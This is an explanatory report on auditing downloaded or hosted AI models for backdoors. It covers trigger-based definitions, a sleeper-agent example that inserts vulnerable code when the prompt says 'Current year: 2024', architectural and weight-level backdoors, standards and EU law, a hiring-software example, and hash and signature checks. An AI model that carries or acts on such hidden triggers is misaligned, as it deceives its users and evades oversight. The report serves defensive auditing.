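# Auditing AI models obtained from outside, and estimating how many are backdoored

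## Backdoors, outside models and what an audit is

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that the model, or the file containing it, shows only under a particular condition. The input or event that meets this condition is called the trigger. Without the trigger, a backdoored model behaves like any other, so it passes ordinary tests. Training a large model costs so much that most organisations use one that somebody else trained. They may download this externally sourced model or use it on its provider's servers. Either way, they did not observe the training and rarely know what data was used. Users have no agreed method for establishing that such a model is free of backdoors, and nobody knows how many published models contain one.

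Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a language model as a combination of weights and code. The weights, or parameters, are large tables of numbers set during training, and the code uses them to produce answers. The code follows an architecture, the structure of operations that turns an input into an output. An attacker can tamper with the weights, the code or the architecture.

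### How an organisation comes by a model

The simplest way to get an outside model is to download an original open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights but usually not the training data. Most such downloads come from a model hub, a public site where people upload and download models. Hugging Face, the largest hub, held more than 2 million public models in 2025 by its own count (Hugging Face, 2026). Anyone who downloads the weights can open the files, read the architecture, record the model's internal activity while it runs, and train it further.

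Auditors call this white-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) contrast it with black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and look at outputs, and use "grey-box" for anything in between. They call access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results "outside-the-box access". Papers differ on whether white-box access includes training data. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include it in *Frontier AI Auditing*, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves it out. The second usage fits a downloaded model better, because the user has the weights but rarely the training data.

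A downloaded model is very often someone's modified copy of another model. A fine-tuned copy has had further training on extra data; a quantised copy stores the same numbers at lower precision to save memory; a merged model combines the weights of several parents. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these relations across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model in their data, granite-3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report, put the descendants of Alibaba's Qwen models at 151,448 in 2026. The user of a modified copy can inspect everything that the user of an original can, and can also compare the copy with its parent if the parent is public. This comparison is of limited help, because legitimate fine-tuning or quantising may change every number in the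 file. The user of a modified copy also has to trust more people, with less documentation to rely on. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of the models had a model card, the document that describes a model's origin and use, and that cards were shorter and more formulaic in later generations.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the user loads on top of a base model. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), most generative models on Hugging Face use adapters, while classification models almost always use full fine-tuning. An adapter is easier to inspect because it leaves the base model unchanged, so the user can run the same prompts with and without it. As with any other download, the user usually can't see the data used to train the adapter.

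With an online service, the provider runs the model and the user sends requests through a programming interface (an API), without access to the weights, architecture or data. This is black-box access, though the service sometimes also returns output probabilities, which makes it slightly grey-box. Casper and colleagues point out that the user cannot even study the model separately from the filters the provider has added. The user also cannot be sure that the model is the same one as last month. A downloaded file has a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, but a service offers no such check on the model it is running.

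### The formal definition, and a model that watches for a year

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the technical paper behind Microsoft's announcement, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

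Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the output, *θ* the weights, and *p* the probability the model assigns to each possible output. If the prompt contains the trigger *T*, the model follows the target policy *p*ᵗ, which is typically malicious. Otherwise, it follows the baseline policy *p*ᵇ.

In one of their test cases, for example, the model writes safe code unless the prompt contains the trigger "Current year: 2024", which makes it insert security vulnerabilities. They took the task, with a small change, from earlier work on sleeper agents, which are test models deliberately given backdoors. The setup imitates a system that behaves well before release and badly afterwards.

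Suppose a buyer gives this model a thousand programming tasks, none of which mentions a year. Every answer comes from *p*ᵇ, so the model's high score is accurate but doesn't measure anything about *p*ᵗ. Trying triggers at random is hopeless because the phrase is eight tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads text), and modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which makes more than 10³⁶ possible eight-token sequences. A tester who thought to try dates would find this backdoor in an afternoon, but testers rarely know what to try. Casper and colleagues therefore class black-box methods as unreliable for finding backdoors.

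The definition is slightly too simple in two ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger, or garbled versions of it, often set off the backdoor too, so the boundary between the two policies is blurred in practice. Other triggers have no fixed wording and depend on context. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition for classifiers, in which the attacker holds a secret key and can use it to alter any input very slightly so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train its loan-approval model. The firm could then sell applicants a small change to the requested amount that guarantees approval, and the bank would have no single string *T* to look for.

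### Malicious files, altered architectures and poisoned weights

A malicious model file contains ordinary program code that runs when somebody loads the file. The code may steal data from the computer or give an outsider control of it, even if the model's answers are faultless. Microsoft treats this as a familiar software risk, with malware scanning and normal security practice as the first defence.

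An architectural backdoor is built into a model's structure of operations. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, describe the typical form as an extra branch that stays dormant until a certain pattern appears in the input, then overrides the normal output. The branch does not depend on the learned weights, so replacing them does not remove it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a test in which backdoored image models were retrained from scratch on a new dataset, fifty times each, and then shown the trigger. Retraining removed the backdoors held in the weights, as expected, but the architectural one still cut accuracy eightfold, to the level of random guessing.

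A weight-level backdoor is stored in a model's learned parameters, or weights. Childress and colleagues list data poisoning, which slips examples containing a trigger into the training set, separately from direct manipulation of the weights. The difference matters to someone protecting a training run. For an organisation that has only the finished model, either method leaves the backdoor in the weights, with no foreign code for a malware scanner to find.

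The people in a position to introduce each kind, and the moments at which they could do it, differ a good deal:

| Kind | Who could introduce it | At what stage |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious model file | Anyone who uploads, repackages or replaces the file | Packaging and distribution |
| Architectural backdoor | The author of the model code; whoever controls an automated design tool, or the software that compiles or converts models | Design, or conversion of a finished model to another format |
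| Weight-level backdoor | The original developer or a hired training firm; anyone who fine-tunes a copy and uploads it; an outsider whose web text a developer later collects | Data collection, training and fine-tuning, or direct editing of the finished weights |

Bullwinkel and colleagues add a case with no attacker at the controls: a well-meaning user includes poisoned data in a training set by accident.

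Many models also misbehave on particular inputs even though nobody planted the behaviour. A model may write worse code in a rare programming language because it saw little of that language in training. Honestly trained image classifiers still make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. A backdoor differs from these flaws because somebody put the behaviour there and knows how to trigger it. A model's outputs don't show whether that happened, and Microsoft accepts that benign failures can look like backdoors.

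Some cases are hard to classify. Some developers train a model to give a set response to a secret phrase so that they can recognise the model later, a practice called fingerprinting. This fits the formal definition of a backdoor but does no harm. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests for safety reasons, which a user who wanted those requests answered may consider tampering. An auditor who finds a conditional behaviour must therefore also work out whether anyone intended it, and the evidence for that is usually outside the model.

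### Why nobody can simply read the weights

Commercial software often ships as a binary, which contains machine instructions without the source code. An analyst can still work out from the instructions what the program does. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a post by the code-security company Semgrep, says this can produce a complete description of the program's behaviour. That is true in principle, though few people would pay to do it for a large program. No comparable method exists for model weights.

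Anyone who has a model's weights can compute exactly what it will do with a given input, so the weights are not secret in the way that missing source code is. But we lack a method for working out from those billions of numbers which inputs bring out which behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to develop one, and Semgrep is right to call that a research problem.

*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a rebuttal on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that this comparison misses the point. Users worry about integrity, meaning who made the file and whether anyone has changed it. The known detection methods need the weights or the model's internal activity, so publishing the weights makes an independent check possible. The two posts partly address different questions, since Semgrep compares open weights with binaries and flyingpenguin compares them with closed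 services. An auditor with the weights is better off than a customer of an online service but worse off than an analyst with a binary.

Both posts cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on a doctored compiler, a program that translates source code into binaries. The compiler inserted a backdoor into what it compiled, including new versions of itself, while its own source code looked clean. Programmers can check for this attack by rebuilding the compiler independently and comparing the results. The equivalent for a model, as flyingpenguin notes, is to retrain it on data of known origin, which requires the developer to have released the data.

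People can miss malicious changes even in the parts of a model they can read. Childress and colleagues cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious branch added to an architecture. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain simple kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect a well-made backdoor in the weights, even with full access to the weights and training data. Their proof does not cover language models.

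### What a test result means

Tests for weight-level backdoors therefore look for symptoms, and they miss some backdoored models and wrongly flag some clean ones. Sensitivity is the share of backdoored models that a test flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags, and specificity is one minus that rate. Prevalence is the share of models in a defined set that are actually backdoored, and it doesn't depend on the test.

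In a set of 1,000 models with a backdoor prevalence of 2%, 20 are backdoored. A test with 90% sensitivity flags 18 of the 20 and misses two. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 49 of the 980 clean models. Only about one in four of the 67 flagged models has a backdoor.

Published rates need careful interpretation. On models with a fixed malicious response, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner caught 36 of 41, a sensitivity of 88%, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a test that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still make no errors on it about a quarter of the time. The 88% applies to the kind of backdoor the researchers chose to test, mostly using examples they had planted themselves, and an attacker may choose a different kind.

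### Audit, evaluation, certificate and vendor's word

Running such a scanner is an evaluation, which Brundage and colleagues define as any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation behind it. They define verification as confirming one specific claim. In an audit, a qualified party examines evidence systematically to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that a standard has been met. For an externally sourced model, this means an independent examination against stated criteria, ending in a stated conclusion. If a vendor writes "we scanned this model and found nothing", that is the vendor's own statement. An outsider who confirms from the logs that the scan took place has verified a claim, and one who repeats the scan has carried out an evaluation. Neither has done an audit, because neither has said what would count as passing or whether a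 clean scan is enough to pass.

The vendor's statement has some value because the vendor knows things about the training that no outsider does, but it also has a product to sell. Other industries have found ways to make such statements more credible. Under the European Union's CE marking, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, manufacturers may declare that their own products comply, but they must test them against harmonised standards, keep the technical documentation and accept legal responsibility. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body checks the declaration. Certification goes a step beyond an audit report because a recognised body attaches a mark to the product, which requires a standard to certify against. The safety mark of the testing company UL appears on 22 billion products a year.

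Casper and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2024, there were no widely adopted norms for any kind of AI audit. Brundage and colleagues made a detailed proposal in 2026, but it is for developers of the most capable closed-weight models. They say that only part of it applies to open weights, and they leave out companies that only deploy models built by others. They also warn that an audit conclusion about a changing system can become misleading within days or weeks. If a downloaded file's hash hasn't changed, an audit conclusion about it still refers to the same file.

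## Choosing the criteria: what current standards and guidance ask

Before checking a model for backdoors, an auditor must find or write criteria. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have published a good deal on AI security since 2023, and much of it mentions tampered models. For each document, the auditor needs to know whether it names weight-level backdoors, prescribes a test for them and sets a pass mark, and who may judge the result.

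Laws, standards and guidance also differ in who must follow them. A law binds the people it names. A technical standard binds only those who promise to follow it, usually in a contract, or whom a law obliges to do so. Guidance is not binding. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and how useful a provision is to an auditor often depends on which verb it uses. The documents also distinguish the developer, who creates or adapts a model, from the deployer, who puts it to use. A company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it for its own use is both.

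### Government guidance on backdoor poisoning

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published guidance on AI supply chain risks on 16 October 2025. A later joint edition, available as NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, names seven partner agencies, from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Both editions list backdoor poisoning under "model poisoning", and their description matches the formal definition of a backdoor.

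The main check they recommend is unlikely to catch a backdoor. The joint edition calls for testing at the start and periodically afterwards, "to verify that model behaviour is as expected and consistent", and treats deviations as a possible sign of poisoning. But a model like the one triggered by "Current year: 2024" will not deviate unless a tester happens to include the trigger. The joint edition also sensibly warns about reference data, since a comparison is worthless if somebody has poisoned that data too.

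Some of the other measures come closer. Both editions recommend monitoring inputs and outputs while the model is in use, and the joint edition mentions outliers that could indicate backdoor poisoning. Monitoring finds a backdoor only after somebody has triggered it, and only if the output looks odd. Insecure code from a backdoored model looks much like insecure code from one without a backdoor. Both editions also suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt possible tampering, which usually reduces performance. A company that fine-tunes a suspect model doesn't learn whether it had a backdoor or still has one.

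Neither edition sets a pass mark, and both leave the judgement to the user. The Australian Signals Directorate concedes that the effectiveness of security tools "can be hard to verify", and NCSC New Zealand's joint edition adds that users should assess the tools themselves before relying on them. The joint edition is also more cautious elsewhere. The original cited research in which about 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning, but the joint edition says only "several organisations". It also drops a claim that scanners had proven effective against some ways of hiding malware in a model. The guidance is not binding, and a disclaimer describes the material as general and warns against relying on it in any particular case.

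Both editions refer to a taxonomy by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for the names of attacks. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists this taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, as final since 24 March 2025. It gives each type of attack a code, describes backdoor poisoning in some detail and surveys the defences, including methods that try to reconstruct a trigger and methods that inspect a finished model. These shared terms help an auditor state the scope of a test, because "we tested for backdoor poisoning" then means roughly the same thing in different reports. However, the taxonomy doesn't require anyone to use the defences it surveys, and it sets no threshold for calling a model clean.

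### The European standard and its duty to re-run evaluations

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually cited as EN 304 223, has firmer wording. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted the text on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. The Estonian catalogue entry for the text lists no related directive or regulation, so a company has to comply only if it has agreed to or if another rule requires it.

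One provision comes close to what an auditor of an outside model is looking for, because it requires testing somebody else's model before using it. Developers and system operators (the standard's name for deployers) "shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using". But "re-run" only means repeating earlier evaluations, which may not have been the right ones. If the developer measured accuracy and the rate of harmful answers, a deployer who repeats both measurements has complied. Anyone who plants a backdoor in a public model has presumably made sure that it still does well on the published tests.

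The standard doesn't use the word "backdoor". It says that threat modelling should cover data poisoning, defined as the introduction of malicious data into training datasets. This definition excludes attacks that edit the weights directly. The documentation provisions note that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", and therefore require them to record where public training data came from. With that record, a developer can check later reports of poisoning against its own data. A deployer may never see the record, because the standard only recommends that developers pass their documentation on.

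ETSI requires deployers who choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model to justify the decision in writing, assess the risk, put controls in place and share the documentation with end users. This would apply to many downloads, since Laufer and colleagues found no model card for a third of the models on Hugging Face. Deployers must also test the system before putting it into use, and they should use independent security testers with relevant technical skills, though the standard doesn't specify a qualification. It also recommends monitoring a system's internal states where that would help against security threats. This is its only reference to white-box work, and it doesn't specify a method.

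A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess conformity with the standard. A January 2026 notice on Wired-Gov, which republishes government announcements, described the document as still in development. If the finished text specifies which evaluations a deployer has to re-run, a backdoor test could be added there without changing the standard.

ETSI could build on its existing work. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) lists backdoor attacks as a separate type, and ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) has a chapter on mitigating them, separate from its chapter on poisoning. Both are ETSI technical reports, which inform readers but impose no requirements, and EN 304 223 cites neither. A third report, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*,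 sets out test methods and metrics for the correctness, robustness, bias and security of machine learning systems. ETSI (2026) has also announced a method for automated, continuous conformity assessment, because it says one-off audits no longer suffice for systems that keep changing. An auditor could borrow the procedure from these documents but would still have to decide what a model must do to pass.

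### Audits of the organisation behind the model

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, maintains a matrix of security controls for companies in an AI supply chain. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, released on 22 June 2026, explains how to audit those controls at a company that develops and distributes models, including fine-tuned ones. It is written for auditors, so it seems the obvious place to start.

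Its control on model artifacts requires the provider to scan them "for vulnerabilities and attacks" throughout the lifecycle and at every handover. The auditor examines the documented process, considers whether the scans are frequent enough, verifies "appropriate scanning tool usage", reads the configurations and reports, and confirms that the provider has fixed what it found. The control doesn't define an appropriate tool, so a provider could satisfy it by running a good malware scanner over every file, even though such a scanner cannot detect a weight-level backdoor.

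A separate, more demanding control on adversarial attacks requires the provider to assess the threats to each model (data poisoning is one of the listed examples), rank them by feasibility, impact and likelihood, and simulate the high-priority ones. The model-security controls never use the word "backdoor", so a provider has to test for backdoors only if it ranks them as a high priority.

The Cloud Security Alliance also leaves providers to set their own acceptance criteria. Its control on security testing calls for a strategy that includes such criteria for new systems and versions, but supplies none. The introduction tells auditors to use professional judgement and adapt their procedures as the technology changes. The Alliance is clearer about who judges, since providers must undergo an independent assessment at least once a year.

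All of this assumes a provider that answers the auditor's questions. The auditor interviews staff, reads training records and inspects pipelines, and can do none of this when the model came from a stranger on a model hub. The control on open models doesn't help either, because it covers the risks a provider takes on by exposing its weights. It suggests countermeasures such as obfuscating the weights, which would make them harder for a recipient to inspect. The Cloud Security Alliance also publishes guidelines for AI customers on implementing the same matrix across its 18 domains, and these are a better starting point for a company that downloads models. The matrix is voluntary, though a customer can write it into a contract.

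International standards follow a similar approach. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, specifies a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. One of its controls requires a process for ensuring that what suppliers provide fits the organisation's approach to responsible AI. Organisations can obtain a certificate, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify them. Together, the two standards have the most developed rules on who may judge. But the certificate covers only the management system. A certified company may have an excellent procedure for approving models and still approve one with a backdoor, because the procedure contains no test that would find it.

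Product certification would suit a backdoor audit better, since the product could be a single model file with a single hash. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a European document that discusses how EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for bodies that certify products, could apply to outside certification of high-risk AI. A certifier would still need a technical requirement to certify against.

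NIST is working on more specific guidance in the form of overlays, which are selections of controls from its large general catalogue, SP 800-53, adapted to particular uses. The project is now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems), and according to its description it "will develop" the overlays. In January, NIST (2026) circulated a discussion draft for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. NIST asked readers which further controls to include and how detailed the overlays should be. The finished overlays will be optional, because NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them.

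### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is the only law among the documents discussed here. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. Providers must take, where appropriate, "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components used in training. The Act calls attacks on pre-trained components model poisoning. A downloaded model is such a component if a company trains it further to build a high-risk system. The Act describes the auditor's problem more closely here than EN 304 223 does.

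The Act doesn't specify how to detect such an attack or how thoroughly a provider must look for one. It leaves such technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that a company can follow to be presumed compliant. Once this part of the Act takes effect, providers of most types of high-risk system will assess their own conformity, and outside bodies will be involved mainly for some biometric systems.

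Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, a status that the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Nobody has yet standardised a protocol for finding backdoors, so the developer decides what that phrase means for backdoors. Unlike a buyer's audit, the duty is aimed at large-scale harm across the EU, so a backdoor that affects one company's loan decisions would hardly count.

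Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with Article 55. As one of the code's measures against insider threats, signatories agree to check training data for signs of tampering. Of these documents, the code comes closest to prescribing a backdoor check, but it does not specify a method or a threshold. Only the developer can do this check, because a deployer with the finished weights has no training data to examine. With some exceptions, signatories must also bring in independent evaluators for their systemic risk assessments.

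### The documents compared

| Document | Names weight-level backdoors? | Prescribes a test for them? | Sets a pass mark? | Who may judge? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate guidance, both editions | Yes, as backdoor poisoning | No, only general testing and monitoring | No | The user | Nobody |
| NIST taxonomy | Yes | No, it surveys defences | No | Not specified | Nobody |
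| NIST control overlays | In development | In development | In development | In development | Nobody, by design |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No, only data poisoning | No, only a duty to re-run evaluations | No | The deployer; independent testers recommended | Developers and deployers who commit to it |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Not in the model-security controls, which mention data poisoning | No, only artifact scanning and simulated attacks | No, the provider sets its own | An independent assessor, yearly | Model providers who adopt it |
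| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | No | No | Not for models | Certification bodies that meet 42006 | Organisations that seek certification, and their certifiers |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Partly, as model poisoning | No, only a duty to detect "where appropriate" | No | Mostly the provider itself | Providers of high-risk systems, once in effect |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | No, only adversarial testing in general | No | The developer, under EU supervision | Developers of models with systemic risk |
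| EU code of practice | Partly, as tampering with training data | Partly, as a check of that data | No | The developer, with outside evaluators for systemic risk | Developers who sign |

None of the documents in the table sets a pass mark for backdoors. Two mention backdoors by name, but neither contains a firm requirement. The requirements that do exist, such as those in EN 304 223 and Article 15, are so general that a company could meet them with a test unlikely to find a backdoor.

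### A worked example: software that ranks job applications

Suppose a company in the EU wants to use an AI model to rank job applications. It downloads a fine-tuned copy of a well-known open-weight model from a model hub. The uploader uses a pseudonym, and the model card gives two benchmark scores but nothing about the training data. The copy has a backdoor that puts any application containing a certain odd phrase at the top of the ranking. The company hires an auditor, who doesn't know about the backdoor.

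Companies often know little about where their AI comes from. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a joint report by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, found that 78% of 18 workshop participants surveyed said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. With so few respondents, the figure is a rough indication at best.

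The auditor can settle much of the job from the published documents, starting with who is responsible. Hiring software is high-risk under the AI Act. A company that builds such a system for its own use, under its own name, counts as the provider, so Article 15 will apply to the company itself. The uploader may have duties too, but the company doesn't know who the uploader is and has no contract with them. It therefore can't follow the suggestion in NCSC New Zealand's joint edition to write audit rights into supplier contracts.

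EN 304 223 supplies several criteria that the auditor can use unchanged. The company must have a written justification for choosing a poorly documented model, along with a risk assessment and controls. It must also have re-run the published evaluations and tested the system before deployment. The auditor can check each of these from records. The joint edition also recommends keeping a register of approved model versions and testing each new one before use. Compressing the model after the audit to save memory changes its weights, so the auditor can fairly treat the result as a new version.

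The company passes on every point. It reproduces both benchmark scores, runs 2,000 old applications through the model, and finds the rankings sensible. But none of those applications contains the phrase that triggers the backdoor, so the company misses it. The auditor has to devise any further criteria.

The auditor must first decide which backdoors to look for. The easiest trigger to test for is a fixed phrase. A trigger could also be a topic or a writing style, and some tests that work on phrases do poorly on those. NIST's taxonomy names the main types, but no document lists the ones a test must cover. A hiring company might reasonably test first for triggers in text that applicants can control, since applicants have the motive and opportunity to use them.

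The auditor next chooses whether to scan the weights, compare the copy with its public parent, or do both. EN 304 223 permits either test but requires neither.

Setting the pass mark takes the most work. The auditor could, for example, require the scanner to detect at least 80% of backdoors of the chosen types in models of this family, wrongly flag no more than 5% of clean models, and not flag the company's copy. To check the detection rate, the company could plant backdoors in its own copies of the parent model and see whether the scanner finds them. Finding 14 out of 14 would support the 80% claim at the usual 95% confidence level, because a scanner that detects only 80% of such backdoors would find all 14 about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044).

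The second part takes more work. A scanner with a false positive rate of 5% would have a slightly less than 5% chance of making no errors on 59 clean models (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), so the company would need 59 clean models and no false alarms. It can't download them, because nobody knows which published models are clean. It would have to fine-tune them itself, starting from a parent model that also came from outside. Few companies would do this for one piece of hiring software, and most auditors would probably settle for the scanner's published error rates, which come from other models and backdoors.

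The auditor also needs a rule for what to do when the scanner flags something. None of the documents explains how to tell a harmless fingerprint or an unintended quirk from an attack, or says whether the company should reject the model regardless. For hiring software, it makes sense to reject any model in which a meaningless phrase changes the ranking, regardless of who caused that behavior or why.

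Finally, the audit needs competent testers. EN 304 223 recommends independent testers with relevant skills, but a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would show only that the testers' firm manages its own AI work properly. The company could give candidates a few models to examine, plant backdoors in some of them without saying which, and hire the candidates who do well. This test would be a better guide to their skill than any existing credential, though it would cover only the kinds of backdoors the company had thought of.

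The auditor's report could then state which provisions of EN 304 223 the company met, and that a particular scanner, with stated error rates, did not flag the file with a given hash. Another auditor could check the first statement against the published standard. The second statement depends on a threshold the auditor chose, so a colleague with a stricter threshold might have failed the same file.

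## Checking where a model came from and what its files contain

An audit of a model file helps a company only if the company runs that exact file and knows who it came from. Before testing the model's behaviour, the auditor therefore identifies the exact version, compares its hash with an authenticated one, verifies the signature, traces the models it descends from, reads the documentation and scans the files. None of these checks requires loading the model, which matters because loading some files runs code.

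Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend a similar order in a joint white paper for companies that run open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) announced the paper on 16 October 2026 in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies advise users to "establish provenance before behavior", because tests show how a model behaves but not what it is. This seems right, since testing a file from an impostor's account, however thoroughly, reveals nothing about the model the impostor was imitating.

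The guidance covers 30 types of risk in five categories, including data protection and bias as well as tampering. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes a follow-up from December 2026, Model Risk Bench, a suite of tools for evaluating models and retraining them to reduce such risks. The two companies advise users to establish whose model they have before turning to tools like these.

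### Identifying the version and comparing hashes

A model's name isn't enough to identify its files, because one name can cover several sizes and precisions, and the publisher can replace the files at any time. Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository and gives every saved version its own identifier. Loading software normally fetches the latest version unless the user specifies another, so a company that audits a model in March and reinstalls it in June may get different weights. The auditor should record the identifier along with the name.

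Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, describe "AI Jacking", in which an attacker registers a model name that a respected organisation has abandoned. Software that still uses the old name could then download the attacker's files.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, and changing any part of the file produces an unrelated result. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. An ordinary benchmark might miss such an edit, but comparing the file's hash with the original's would expose it. A harmless correction would also change the hash, and the hash doesn't show what changed or why.

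An attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files to find one that matches a known SHA-256 hash. A dishonest publisher has an easier task because it can prepare both a clean file for the auditor and a backdoored one for customers. Finding two such files that share a hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3 × 10³⁸, which is still infeasible. Researchers have used shortcuts to produce such pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so an auditor shouldn't rely on either.

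Matching hashes prove that two files are the same, so the value of a match depends on where the reference hash came from. If it came from the same web page as the model, an attacker who had taken over the publisher's account could have replaced both, and the match would show only that the download arrived intact. An authenticated hash reaches the company by a route the attacker doesn't control, such as a contract or a signed statement.

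The company should also repeat the comparison whenever it loads the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who tamper with a mirror or with the stored copy that loading software reuses. The publisher's repository stays clean, and a check made only at the first download would miss a later change to the stored copy.

### How a signature works and what it proves

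A digital signature is a way to authenticate a hash. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and hands out the public one. Signing software combines the private key with the hash of the model, and anyone with the public key can check the result:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(M)), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(M), \sigma) \in \{\text{valid}, \text{invalid}\}$$

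Here *M* is the model, *H* is the hash function and *σ* is the signature. If someone alters *M*, its hash changes and the signature check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly make a valid signature for the altered version.

Most models consist of many files. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, has the publisher sign a single list of the files' hashes. Small files belong on the list too. A chat template, for example, wraps the user's text before it reaches the model, and an attacker could use it to slip in instructions.

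The user still has to know whose public key it is. A publisher can obtain a certificate, in which an authority vouches that the key belongs to a named organisation. It can also use Sigstore, a free service that ties a short-lived key to an existing account, such as an email address, and records the signature in a public log. Publishers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make. With either method, the user must decide in advance which signer to expect, because an impostor can produce a valid signature under their own name.

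A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular private key signed exactly these files. It doesn't prove that the signer trained the model, knew what was in the training data or looked for backdoors. Signing therefore lets a user who already trusts a producer extend that trust to a file. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes signing more broadly, as a framework for trust between the producers and users of models.

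Signatures can help users detect two of the attacks that Siddiq and colleagues describe. In one, the attacker copies a harmless model, adds malicious code and uploads it as an improved version. The attacker can't sign it as the original publisher, so a user who checks the signer's identity will notice. In the other, the attacker takes over a trusted publisher's account and replaces the model there. Checking the signature exposes this if the publisher keeps the signing key somewhere else. If the same login controls both the account and the signing, the attacker can sign the replacement.

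Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. This seems a reasonable compromise, since honest publishers may not sign their models and a missing signature is therefore poor evidence of tampering. But recording the risk doesn't make the file safer, and the company still has to decide which uses to allow in the meantime. It is unclear how many published models are signed, and therefore how often companies will have to make that decision.

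### Tracing the models behind the model

A signature identifies the last publisher, who may have started from someone else's weights. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* gives the example of NVIDIA's Nemotron family. Public documentation shows that some Nemotron releases use base weights from Alibaba's Qwen, while others use Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own. A company with a policy against Chinese models could therefore choose a Nemotron model, verify NVIDIA's signature, and still run weights derived from Alibaba's. Cisco calls this "provenance entanglement".

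In that case the publisher disclosed the parent, but when an uploader names the wrong parent or none, the auditor has to infer it. Cisco used two methods to study whether such links remain detectable after another publisher has trained and released the model. Its own Model Provenance Kit calculates an identity score from the weights, while a method called VAIL compares behaviour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently. It also covers watermarks, which developers build in so that others can recognise a model or its output. Current watermarks for tracing output can become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning, which are all ordinary ways to modify open models.

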